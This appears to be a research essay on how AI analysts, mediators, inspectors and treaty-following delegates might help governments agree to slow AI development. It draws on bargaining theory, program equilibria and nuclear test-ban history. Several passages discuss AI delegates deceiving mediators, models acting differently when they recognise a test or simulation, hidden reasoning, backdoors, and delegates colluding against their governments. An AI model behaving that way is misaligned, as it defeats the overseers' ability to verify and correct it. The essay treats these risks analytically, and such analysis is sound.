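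Bundling several issues sometimes helps as well. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) extends the analysis to sales of several assets at once. When each side owns one of two different assets, the obstacle disappears only if the assets are complements, meaning each is worth more together with the other. A pause and the right to inspect it look like complements, but the comparison is loose because the theory concerns sales of property.

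Proof is a much more promising way around the limit. If an AI inspector could read each government's confidential assessments and certify the true *v* and *c*, the two sides could make every worthwhile deal. Governments would often have a reason to cooperate. If a pause would cost Washington a lot, Washington would want to prove it, so refusing to show anything would suggest that the cost was low. But a government that knows an inspector will read its files can write them to mislead the inspector. It may also have no settled view of the worst terms it would accept, or may worry more about exposing its files than about losing the deal.

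Forethought acknowledges that, because of impossibility theorems, parties will sometimes gain by misleading an AI mediator. It hopes to design mediators so that lying rarely helps a party, helps only a little, or helps in cases the parties can't easily identify. The last option seems fragile, because each government would have its own AI delegate, and a delegate trained to get the best result for its government would be good at recognizing when lying would help.

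### What a mediator can add

A mediator who knows Beijing's cost could tell Washington whether a $60 demand would start a race, but Washington would ignore the warning if the mediator only wanted to prevent races. Such a mediator would say that Beijing will refuse every time, because this makes Washington ask for less. A mediator who wants Washington to do well would give the warning only when it was true, so Washington could believe it. In 2003 the political scientist Andrew Kydd used similar reasoning to argue that a biased mediator can be more credible than a neutral one.

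This is a problem for anyone who wants to train an AI mediator to maximise agreement. Human mediators have to rely on their known interests or reputation to be believed. An AI mediator might instead be believed if engineers from both sides could establish that it doesn't lie, but it would still need a source of information other than Beijing's word.

A mediator can also help by withholding information. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each is either strong or weak. A strong state beats a weak one 80% of the time, and fighting costs each side $20. Fighting is then worth $60 to a strong state if its rival is weak and $30 if its rival is also strong. A strong state that knows its rival is weak will refuse an even split. But if the mediator recommends even splits to both equal and unequal pairs, and keeps what each side tells it private, the strong state can't be sure which kind of rival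 it faces. It will accept $50 if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that its rival is strong. A weak state can then admit its weakness to the mediator without always getting worse terms.

A weak state still needs a reason not to claim to be strong. If the mediator always found a settlement for two states that both claimed strength, every weak state would claim it too. The mediator therefore has to let some of those talks fail. Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani studied in 2015 when this kind of mediation helps. A human diplomat would find it very hard to give up an achievable deal to keep future parties honest. Software could follow such a rule reliably, but it's hard to imagine two nuclear powers agreeing to a mediator that sometimes deliberately lets their talks fail.

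### Deals that somebody will later want to break

Two states that know everything about each other may still be unable to settle. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's explanations for war to AI and gives more weight to commitment problems than to private information.

A large advantage from striking first can prevent a stable agreement. In the $100 example, where fighting costs each side $20, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. Attacking first is then worth $55 to each side, and no split of $100 gives both that much. If the first attacker wins only 65% of the time, attacking first is worth $45, so any split that gives each side at least $45 is stable. The AI equivalent is one side secretly racing ahead during a pause in development. An inspector that reported this within a day would shrink the head start and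 so make more deals stable, provided the other side could respond quickly.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, since European leaders had lived in peace with the same weapons before 1914. He also thinks that states in a stag hunt could easily solve the problem by talking. This challenges anyone who describes the AI race as a stag hunt and then recommends new technology to escape it. If the description is accurate and the governments understand it, talking might be enough. The technology becomes useful when each side doubts that the other sees the situation the same way.

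Shifts in power create an obstacle that is harder to remove. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 each year, and each values next year at 90% of this year, so that the whole stream is worth 10. One state would win a war for all of it with probability 50% today, but only 20% from next year onwards. If war costs this declining state 1, fighting now is worth 4 to it. Its rival could hand over everything this year, but from next year would have no reason to leave it more than 0.1 a year, the most it could then expect from fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9 to the declining state, so it attacks, even though a lasting split would have been better for both.

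Better forecasting doesn't help when states already agree on who is getting stronger. An AI analyst that accurately predicted the shift in power might only convince a hesitant government to strike sooner. Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to limit or transfer the source of its new strength. A cap on AI training would do this if the rival could check it, so an AI inspector might make a deal possible. An enforcer that applied a penalty agreed in advance would also help. Some theorists hope to make promises binding through software whose code both sides can read, although commitment tools could also reward whichever side commits first.

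Some concessions make the problem worse by strengthening the side that receives them. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Offering a country advanced chips in return for joining a slowdown would be similarly risky, since it would need them to break out of the slowdown. Fearon notes that the problem arises only if even the smallest possible transfer sharply changes the balance of power. Small batches of chips, each released after a successful inspection, should therefore be safer than one large delivery.

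Stakes that seem indivisible can often be divided with some ingenuity. Fearon mentions Mafia families that allocated construction contracts by lottery. Governments could build the first ASI jointly, share its profits, or agree that nobody builds it, even though it looks like a single prize. An AI could draft dozens of such arrangements, but it couldn't make the winner of a lottery share the proceeds or the loser accept the result. Powell (2006) argues that supposedly indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. This seems right for ASI, because whoever holds a decisive military advantage can stop sharing it.

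*The Causes of War*, a UC San Diego lecture, lists the costs of peace as another cause of war, since a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence forever. Similarly, each year of an AI slowdown requires spending on monitoring and deprives people of some of AI's benefits. Cheap AI inspection would reduce only the spending on monitoring.

### Why long agreements are harder to reach

States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep their promises, because cheating today would lose them years of cooperation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but points out that they also have more reason to bargain hard over the terms, because the longer a treaty will last, the more they gain by holding out for a better one.

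Suppose two treaties are available. One gives Washington a benefit of 6 a year and Beijing 4, and the other reverses these amounts. Washington can accept the worse treaty now or refuse for a year, during which both get nothing. If the treaty will expire in three years anyway, Washington can't gain by refusing. If it will last 21 years, Washington can expect to gain by refusing whenever it thinks there's more than a 10% chance that Beijing will give in. Beijing reasons the same way, so both may refuse for a long time. Fearon thinks this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than earlier theories of cooperation do.

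This counts against the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, which has no end date, and in favour of the fixed-period halt that Finke recommends. But states have less reason to keep a shorter agreement as it nears its end, so negotiators have to balance the two problems. An AI drafter could suggest review dates and terms that adjust automatically, but a capable AI delegate may just be better at working out that its government should hold out. Rapid AI progress reduces the incentive to hold out because it makes each month of delay more dangerous.

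### Races in which information helps or hurts

Several economists have modelled AI races directly. In an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, developers decide once how much safety to give up for speed, so they cannot respond to what a rival does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets them respond. In its model, two companies each develop AI at a constant speed until they stop for good. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Development also risks a disaster that would end both companies' income, and this risk disappears once both have stopped.

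When the companies observe each other perfectly, neither goes beyond the point where the proportional gain in income from continuing equals the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes. A company can safely stop there because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. But the hazard at that point can be very high. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, both companies continue until it reaches 0.8 per unit of time, whereas they would stop at 0.3 if the market were split evenly whatever they did. An agreement to share profits could therefore reduce the danger more than perfect monitoring alone.

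Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop arrives late. If the news is slow enough, both companies may race until disaster, because neither expects the other to notice its stop in time. In their main example, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1. If a unit of time is a year, disaster would strike within a year of racing about 63% of the time. Racing until disaster is then stable only if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Detecting a stop faster than that should be very easy, so slow detection alone would not keep such companies racing.

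Doubt about the rival does much more damage. Suppose that each company thinks there is only about a one in twelve chance that its rival is rational and not a fanatic that will never stop. Using the same numbers:

- If news takes more than about 28 months on average, both companies can still stop at the same moment, because waiting to see what the rival does is too dangerous. Endless racing is also stable.
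- If news takes between about 7 and 28 months, each prefers to keep going until it learns that the other has stopped. Neither stops, and disaster is certain.
- If news takes less than about 7 months, it pays to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

Moderate improvements in monitoring can therefore make things worse, even though large enough improvements make them safe. An AI inspector that reported daily would be well within the safe range. But if each company puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 5%, they race however quickly monitoring reports. This minimum depends heavily on the numbers assumed, and rises to about 27% with a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3.

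Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the model, in his newsletter *Import AI 468*, that a slowdown would need companies to share information about their AI development and tools to verify it, much as nuclear arms control did. This is reasonable, but the model leaves out the possibility that companies secretly restart after stopping, which inspectors would have to deal with.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) deals with a problem closer to cheating. Companies can agree to develop more slowly, but one that breaks the agreement builds up a lead before its rival finds out. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and detection takes six months, the company that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Any delay in detection leaves joint racing as a possible outcome. Making the capabilities of unreleased models public shortens the delay and allows the slower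 pace to hold under more conditions. An AI inspector that tested these models and published only the scores could provide this information without revealing how the models work.

What the companies learn also matters, because an AI adviser that convinced both of them that disaster was already likely could make them race for longer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the danger persists after everyone stops, companies stop only when the gain from continuing is less than the growth in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. With a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard growing by 0.1, this threshold is 0.5 when the hazard is 0.1, but 0.2 when the hazard is 0.4. A company that would gain 0.3 by continuing therefore stops at the lower hazard and continues at the higher one, where it has less left to lose. To encourage restraint, the adviser would have to show the companies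 how much danger the next step would add.

### Matching obstacles to AI roles

| Obstacle | AI role that might help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The sides judge the same evidence differently | Analyst for each side | A government that still sees no danger in racing |
| Each side hides its limit | Mediator, with an inspector to certify claims | Files written to mislead the inspector |
| A secret sprint would pay | Inspector | A rival that can't respond in time |
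| One side is gaining power | Inspector to check a cap, enforcer to apply penalties | Distrust of the inspector or the enforcer |
| The prize seems indivisible | Drafter of sharing arrangements | A winner that stops sharing |
| A long treaty makes holding out worthwhile | Drafter of short terms and review dates | Less reason to comply near the end |
| Each side doubts that the other would stop | Analysts to show both the same danger, inspector to report quickly | Trust too low for any monitoring to help |

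## Game theory of delegates whose code both sides can read

A government that signs an agreement to slow AI development can't prove that it will still want to comply next year. It might be more convincing if it handed the decision to a program and let the other government read the code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which both players can do this.

Suppose two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means keeping to a slowdown and defecting means racing. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the ordinary game, both therefore defect. In Tennenholtz's version, each state submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither state could do better by changing only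 its own program.

Tennenholtz's best-known program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both states submit this program, each gets a payoff of 3. If Beijing submits anything else, Washington's program defects and Beijing gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable even if the states play only once and no court can punish a breach.

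This test fails if the programs differ by a single space. If American and Chinese engineers each wrote their own version of the same rule, the two versions would defect against each other. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) cites an earlier judgment that the test is too fragile for practical use.

Readable code also allows many equilibria. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, and nearly any outcome that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself can be an equilibrium too, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. For example, Washington's program could cooperate half the time, on condition that Beijing's always cooperates. Washington would then average 4 and Beijing 1.5, which Beijing would still prefer to the 1 it would get by refusing. Programs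 can enforce a deal, but the governments still have to agree on which deal, and Fearon's point about holding out for better terms applies to a binding program at least as much as to a long treaty.

### Programs that search for a proof

A sturdier program bases its choice on what the other program will do, however that program is written. Critch and colleagues describe one called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all mathematical proofs up to a length limit *k* for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only after proving that the other side will too, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

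It is less obvious what happens when DUPOC meets a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it looks as if neither can go first. In fact both cooperate if *k* is large enough, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The argument goes like this:

1. Let P be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with DUPOC".
2. If P has a proof within the length limit, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, which makes P true.
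3. The proof system can establish step 2 from DUPOC's code alone.
4. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.
5. So P has a proof, and with a large enough limit both copies find it and cooperate.

In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues used Löb's theorem to show how programs with unlimited computing time could cooperate. Andrew Critch later proved a version of the theorem that works when proofs have a length limit.

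The same theorem implies that two copies of CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defect against each other, even though CUPOD cooperates by default. The argument above works just as well with "defects" in place of "cooperates". CUPOD's behavior also depends on its limit on proof length. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, since no proof of the other's defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

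*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out many such pairings for a specific proof system. The table gives the moves for large *k*, with the row program's move first (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
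| **Always defects** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **DUPOC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| **CUPOD** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

Whether DUPOC defects against CUPOD was an open problem until this work. The solution relies on symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns DUPOC into CUPOD and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two must therefore make opposite moves against each other. No opponent can exploit DUPOC by defecting while it cooperates, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

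Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a mistake in the earlier paper. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect" and thought it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Instead, it defects against every program once *k* is large. Defecting makes that statement true, because the program then doesn't cooperate, so the condition for defecting is self-fulfilling. The rule is about five lines long and sounds like reasonable self-protection, yet three specialists misjudged it. Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, nine remain unsettled because they depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be.

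A treaty delegate would be far more complicated than any of these programs, so a government shouldn't accept one just because its rule sounds fair. AI could help check delegates. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of formal proof behind Duclaux and colleagues' results in about two months, and a small piece of trusted software verified every step. People had to trust only that software and the human-designed definitions, so this is one of the few jobs in treaty-making where it hardly matters whether the AI is aligned. However, the programs are not ready for use, because searching through all proofs up to a useful length would take far too much computing.

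### Programs that simulate each other

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a design that needs no proofs. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies what that program does.

If both states submit this program, each simulation may start another. Each run has a chance ε of stopping the chain by cooperating, so the chain ends after 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 5%. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the earlier ones copy it. Both states therefore always cooperate and get 3 each.

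Suppose Beijing submits a program that always defects. Washington's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection, so Beijing earns

$$5\varepsilon + 1(1-\varepsilon) = 1 + 4\varepsilon.$$

This is less than 3 as long as ε is below 1/2. If ε is 5%, Beijing would get 1.2 and Washington would get 0.95, slightly less than if it had defected too.

Beijing could also try something subtler, such as a program that cooperates with probability *q*. Washington's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and Beijing earns

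$$1 + 4\varepsilon + (3-5\varepsilon)\,q - (1-\varepsilon)\,q^2.$$

This keeps rising until *q* reaches 1 only if ε is at most 1/3. With ε at 0.4, Beijing would do best by defecting about one time in six, earning slightly more than 3. Deterring occasional defection therefore puts a stricter limit on ε than deterring constant defection, though any small ε deters both.

Cooper and colleagues point out that this kind of program is easy to build and works against programs that are hard to interpret, which would include most modern AI. But it scales badly to more parties, so a three-way treaty would need a different design. If each of three programs simulates the other two, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and the number of simulations keeps growing unless ε is at least 1/2.

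The simulated program must also behave as it would in the real game. If Beijing's program could tell it was being simulated, it could cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game, and earn 5 every time.

### Language models as players

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write strategic code. In the reading test, models read the code for each of 239 human-written strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models were worse at predicting strategies that use randomness, as Oesterheld's program does.

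At 88% accuracy, the model got about 29 of the 239 strategies wrong on a yes-or-no question about the simplest possible opponent. Newer models would probably do better, but these strategies were not written to deceive the reader, as a rival government's delegate might be.

For the writing test, copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote Python programs that played against each other. In each of ten rounds, both agents saw the other's program from the previous round and wrote a new one. The new programs then played ten turns, and each could read the other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped, and ran each pairing ten times. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour.

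Deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents, and honest ones lost only moderately to agents trying to exploit them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then modelled a population in which more successful types spread. In this model, being able to read each other's code did not reliably favour honesty. In the prisoner's dilemma, either honest or deceptive agents could take over and remain stable, while in the coin game pure score-maximisers displaced everyone else.

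It's also doubtful that the honest agents persisted because they could read code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat works because the players meet repeatedly, and it doesn't require access to code. A state might gain a decisive lead from a single breach of an AI slowdown, and reciprocity would then come too late. The experiment doesn't show that language models would discover or accept a binding program in a game they play only once.

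### Agents that obey a treaty

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose something closer to what governments might actually use. A treaty-following agent carries out its government's instructions but refuses any action that would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, the agent would:

- identify the provisions that its goal or plan might breach
- work out the plausible interpretations of each, and consult other law or the rulings of an agreed tribunal if the text is unclear
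- estimate how likely the action is to be a breach
- refuse if that risk is above a level that the treaty allows, and otherwise go ahead

Suppose the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues were in force and an official asked such an agent to schedule a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The agent would refuse because the treaty's ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP. If the official instead asked for four runs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a way to merge the results, the agent would have to decide whether the four count as one run under the treaty. A software lock that only compared each run with the ceiling would allow all four.

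Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that without such a constraint, AI agents will make treaties harder to keep. An agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to law might break a treaty without orders, and other states couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered the breach. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press or worry about prosecution, but AI agents might do none of these. They cite experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated tasks to machines, and in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. They want the law to treat an agent's acts as the acts of the state that deploys it, so that the state can't disown a breach.

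Tennenholtz's program and DUPOC cooperate only if the other side does, while an agent that obeys a treaty unconditionally would keep obeying it after the rival had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, this is the program that always cooperates, which earns 0 against a defector. The treaty would therefore have to specify when a breach by one side releases the other, and each side's agents would need reliable evidence that a breach had happened. An agent that wrongly concluded that the rival had cheated could end the slowdown for both.

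### Whether the published code is the code that runs

Beijing could publish a treaty-following agent and run a different one. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but makes whatever move the player wants, the only stable outcomes without randomisation are those of the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

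Maas and Olasunkanmi note that states could publish the instructions that govern their agents, but would still have to verify that the agents run on those instructions. A government could also pass a forbidden task to another department whose agents the treaty doesn't cover. Hardware that certifies which code a chip is running might solve the first problem, if both sides trusted the hardware. Solving the second would require the treaty to cover enough agents and somebody to know where the chips are, because publishing an agent's instructions doesn't constrain what runs in an undeclared data centre.

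Perfect transparency may not be necessary. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight simple programs. Each program receives only a partial signal about which of the others it faces, and transparency is the share of uncertainty that the signal removes. A program cooperates if the probability it assigns to facing an opponent it would cooperate with is at least its caution level. When the caution level was 80% and programs were judged by their behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 50%, transparency of 14% was enough, while programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

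These thresholds are probably too optimistic for treaties. In the simulations, a program can't control the signal it sends, and nobody can add a ninth program designed to look cooperative. A government that wanted to cheat would design its program that way. Partial evidence can support cooperation when it is hard to fake, so a few checks that a rival can't prepare for may be more useful than a large amount of published code.

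Duclaux and colleagues worry about too much cooperation. Their simulations model AI systems colluding against the people who oversee them, and greater transparency made collusion easier. Two governments that let their delegates read each other's code would give the delegates the means to coordinate, whether on the treaty or on something neither government wants. This is a problem only if the delegates are not aligned with their governments, in which case the same openness that lets Washington's delegate trust Beijing's could help both delegates deceive their governments.

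### Neural networks are hard to read

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers that its developer adjusted during training. Anyone with access can copy these numbers, but nobody can read them the way an engineer reads a program, or use them to prove that the model will never break a treaty.

Having models write out their reasoning doesn't solve this, because the written reasoning may not be what produced the decision, and training that penalises openly bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss experiments in which language models correctly described how lawyers identify customary international law, but then reached their answers by a general search that included unsuitable sources. Training that rewards pleasing the user could also push an agent towards interpretations that suit its own government. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal paper, points out that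 the proposal assumes an AI can reflect on legal questions and reach a decision. AI-written submissions to the 2025 Jessup moot court, a student competition in international law, received average to superior scores, which is some evidence that models are getting better at the legal part. But judges found their substantive analysis weak, and the competition didn't test whether a model would refuse a government's order.

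One way to avoid having to read a delegate's neural network is to use Tennenholtz's fragile test, since comparing two files doesn't require understanding them. Both governments could agree to run the same model with the same instructions and check that the files match. They would then know that neither had a secretly more aggressive version, but they would also share any flaw or hidden backdoor in a model that one of them had probably built. The copies would also receive different information from their governments, so identical files wouldn't guarantee identical behaviour.

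Testing is the practical counterpart of Oesterheld's simulation. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties could stress-test the agents until everyone accepts the agents' interpretations, much as people assess human judges by the consistency of their rulings without reading their minds. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter cheating only if the agent can't distinguish a test from real use. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation.

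A government could also use a neural network to write an ordinary program and let the program make the binding decision, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. Both sides could then inspect a few hundred lines of code instead of the network's billions of weights. This option seems most promising for rules with clear inputs, such as releasing a batch of chips after a successful inspection. It wouldn't work for the four merged training runs, where the delegate needs judgement because the parties didn't foresee the case.

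### The off switch

In Tennenholtz's game, the programs' actions are final, but a real government can turn its delegate off, retrain it or give the forbidden work to people. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that treaty-following agents could make a promise to share AI's benefits nearly irrevocable, which seems too strong. A state with a large lead could switch off the agents distributing the benefits, just as it could abandon the treaty.

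One reply is that the two sides can make it visible when a delegate is switched off, for example by having their delegates exchange proof every hour that they are still running. A missed proof would count as a breach, so the government could still cheat, but not secretly. As with other kinds of verification, this may be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it helps only if the other side can respond before the breach produces a decisive lead.

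If treaty-following agents did most of a country's AI research, switching them off would also stop that work until the government had replacements. But a government that had kept a copy of the model from before its treaty training could replace them within days, so an agreement that relied on this disruption to deter a shutdown would have to cover stored models as well as running ones.

The governments could go further and give their delegates control that is hard to revoke, for example over the licences that advanced chips need to keep working. This would bring the real situation closer to Tennenholtz's game, but it would also create AIs that their own governments can't overrule. If an AI misread the treaty or was misaligned, its government would have given away its main means of correcting it. Giving up control in this way would also let a government commit to a threat before its rival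 could respond.

The governments could reduce the danger by letting officials from both countries stop the delegate together but not separately. They could also keep AI judgement out of the lock and use a short program that stops renewing licences when a monitored cluster exceeds its limit. Such a program would suit the draft treaty's compute ceiling much better than its ban on research into more efficient algorithms. Enforcing the ban would require deciding what counts as that research, and neither government is likely to leave the decision to a machine it can't switch off.

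## When technical analysis helped arms control and when it stalled it

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. Much of the argument was about how to tell small underground explosions from small earthquakes, which look similar on a seismograph. The United States refused any ban it couldn't check, so the governments sent physicists and seismologists to Geneva to work on the problem. Few negotiations are closer to the idea of having AI systems analyse and inspect a slowdown in AI development.

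The arms-control record is only a rough guide to how AI could help states and developers agree. Technical analysis had a large effect in only a few arms-control talks, and historians notice those talks because it did. No one has a list of the talks that failed for lack of an analyst. The analysts were also people, who worked slowly, knew what their governments wanted and could be wrong for years without anyone finding out. Most of the public documents are American, so the evidence about Soviet motives comes largely from memoirs and from what American officials heard or guessed.

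### The experts' conference of 1958

President Eisenhower insisted that scientists agree on a way to monitor a nuclear test ban before diplomats discussed the ban itself. The historian Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called this a delaying tactic. Khrushchev gave way in May 1958, and experts from eight countries met in Geneva that July.

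Pressure waves, radio signals and radioactive debris revealed explosions in the air, but underground tests were harder to monitor. The American network around the Soviet Union could already detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15) but could not identify them, according to Lay's *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a paper for the US National Security Council. The experts had seismic measurements from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test.

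*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's inside account for the CIA, describes how a conference of Western and Soviet scientists settled the size of the monitoring network. The Western scientists wanted about 650 stations to identify one-kiloton explosions anywhere in the world. The Soviets proposed 100. The Western side then suggested raising the threshold to five kilotons, which required 160 to 170 stations by its own calculations and 130 by the Soviet ones. Just before the conference ended, the Soviets accepted the Western figure, which meant 15 to 20 stations inside the Soviet Union, each with a staff of at least 30. They also accepted that planes sampling the air over Soviet territory might carry foreign observers, and that inspectors would have to visit the sites of some events that instruments couldn't explain.

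Many American delegates had arrived believing that Moscow wanted a ban it could evade. Scoville reports that every Western representative he discussed this with changed his mind. A government planning to cheat would have welcomed a less sensitive network, but the Soviets had pressed for one that could detect a single kiloton. He predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a halt in testing rather than risk being caught cheating. In 1961 it did so, announcing new tests a day before the first one. The technical talks had given Western officials better evidence of Soviet intentions than a declaration could, because a government planning to cheat would have been arguing for a network that might catch it.

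The experts finished on 21 August 1958. The next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year and open negotiations. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), he stressed that the Soviet experts also thought supervision was technically possible. The experts' report helped him against the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme and wanted to go on testing. Washington had also been under great political pressure since Moscow announced in March that it was stopping its own tests, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), an annotated collection of declassified documents. The experts had left two political questions open: who would staff the monitoring posts, and who would decide when to inspect.

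### One set of data, two readings

The agreement among the scientists lasted about four months. In October 1958 the United States completed a test series called Hardtack II, which included five underground explosions strong enough to produce useful seismic data. In January 1959 American negotiators announced that small explosions would be harder to identify than the experts had thought. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned him that this would look to Moscow like a breach of faith. The Soviets refused for months to consider the data. When scientists from both sides met again that November, they drew different lines through the results. If *M* is an explosion's seismic magnitude and *Y* its yield in kilotons, their formulas were

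$$M_{\text{US}} = 3.65 + \log_{10} Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_{\text{Soviet}} = 4.2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y.$$

For one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so this small difference greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes stronger than a one-kiloton test. In 1958 the experts had estimated about 10,000 a year worldwide. The Americans now raised the number to 25,000, while the Soviets cut it to 7,400 and then to 3,000.

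The gap came mostly from choices about which data to trust. The Soviets considered readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion unreliable and left them out, while the Americans kept every reading. The Soviets also rejected the American seismograph because it didn't match the specification agreed in 1958. The head of the American team replied that no existing instrument did. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether there should be a ban.

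If two governments each ask their own AI analysts how much a rival could hide during a slowdown, they might get conflicting answers even if neither AI lies. They could reduce this risk by agreeing on which data count and how to treat odd readings before anyone sees the results.

The Americans also brought a new theory to the talks, that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would shake the ground much less. Scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had worked it out at the suggestion of Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a ban. This "decoupling" might weaken the signal as much as 300-fold, making a 300-kiloton test look like one kiloton. Even the physicist Hans Bethe, who strongly supported a ban, defended the theory at the talks. But hiding a 10-kiloton test would take a cavity of about a million cubic metres, and Robert Bacher, who led an official American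 review, doubted that this was practical.

In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that about 1,700 seismic events a year in the Soviet Union were as strong as a half-kiloton explosion. He said that unless inspectors visited all of them, they would have a negligible chance of identifying even one of a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

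According to Burr and Montford, the Air Force office that analysed the Hardtack data had badly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists had rightly challenged the figures, and some Air Force scientists had doubts too, but the work was so secret that a proper review took several years. This is the strongest evidence from the test-ban talks that better analysis could have helped, since the error made the hardest issue look harder just as Eisenhower was deciding what he could accept. An AI analyst might have found the error sooner, but only if the Air Force had given it access to the files.

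Correcting the mistake did not produce a treaty either. By July 1962 the American research programme Vela had found that fewer earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests than previously thought. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on that month records that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, reportedly said on arriving in Geneva that stations inside the Soviet Union might no longer be necessary. Washington told him the same day that it had not decided to abandon the stations or to ask for fewer inspections. Moscow argued that the new findings made inspections unnecessary.

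### Whether the doubts were sincere

In 1962 the political commentator Robert Gilpin blamed the Soviet scientists for the breakdown of the 1959 talks and accused them of using specious arguments to discredit the American data. Barth read the verbatim records and found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. One of Burr and Montford's documents counts against Barth's finding on at least one point. In December 1959 Harold Brown, a physicist advising the American delegation, wrote that the Soviets had accepted the decoupling theory in private discussions and then denied it in public sessions. Records of the formal meetings would not show what the Soviets had accepted in private.

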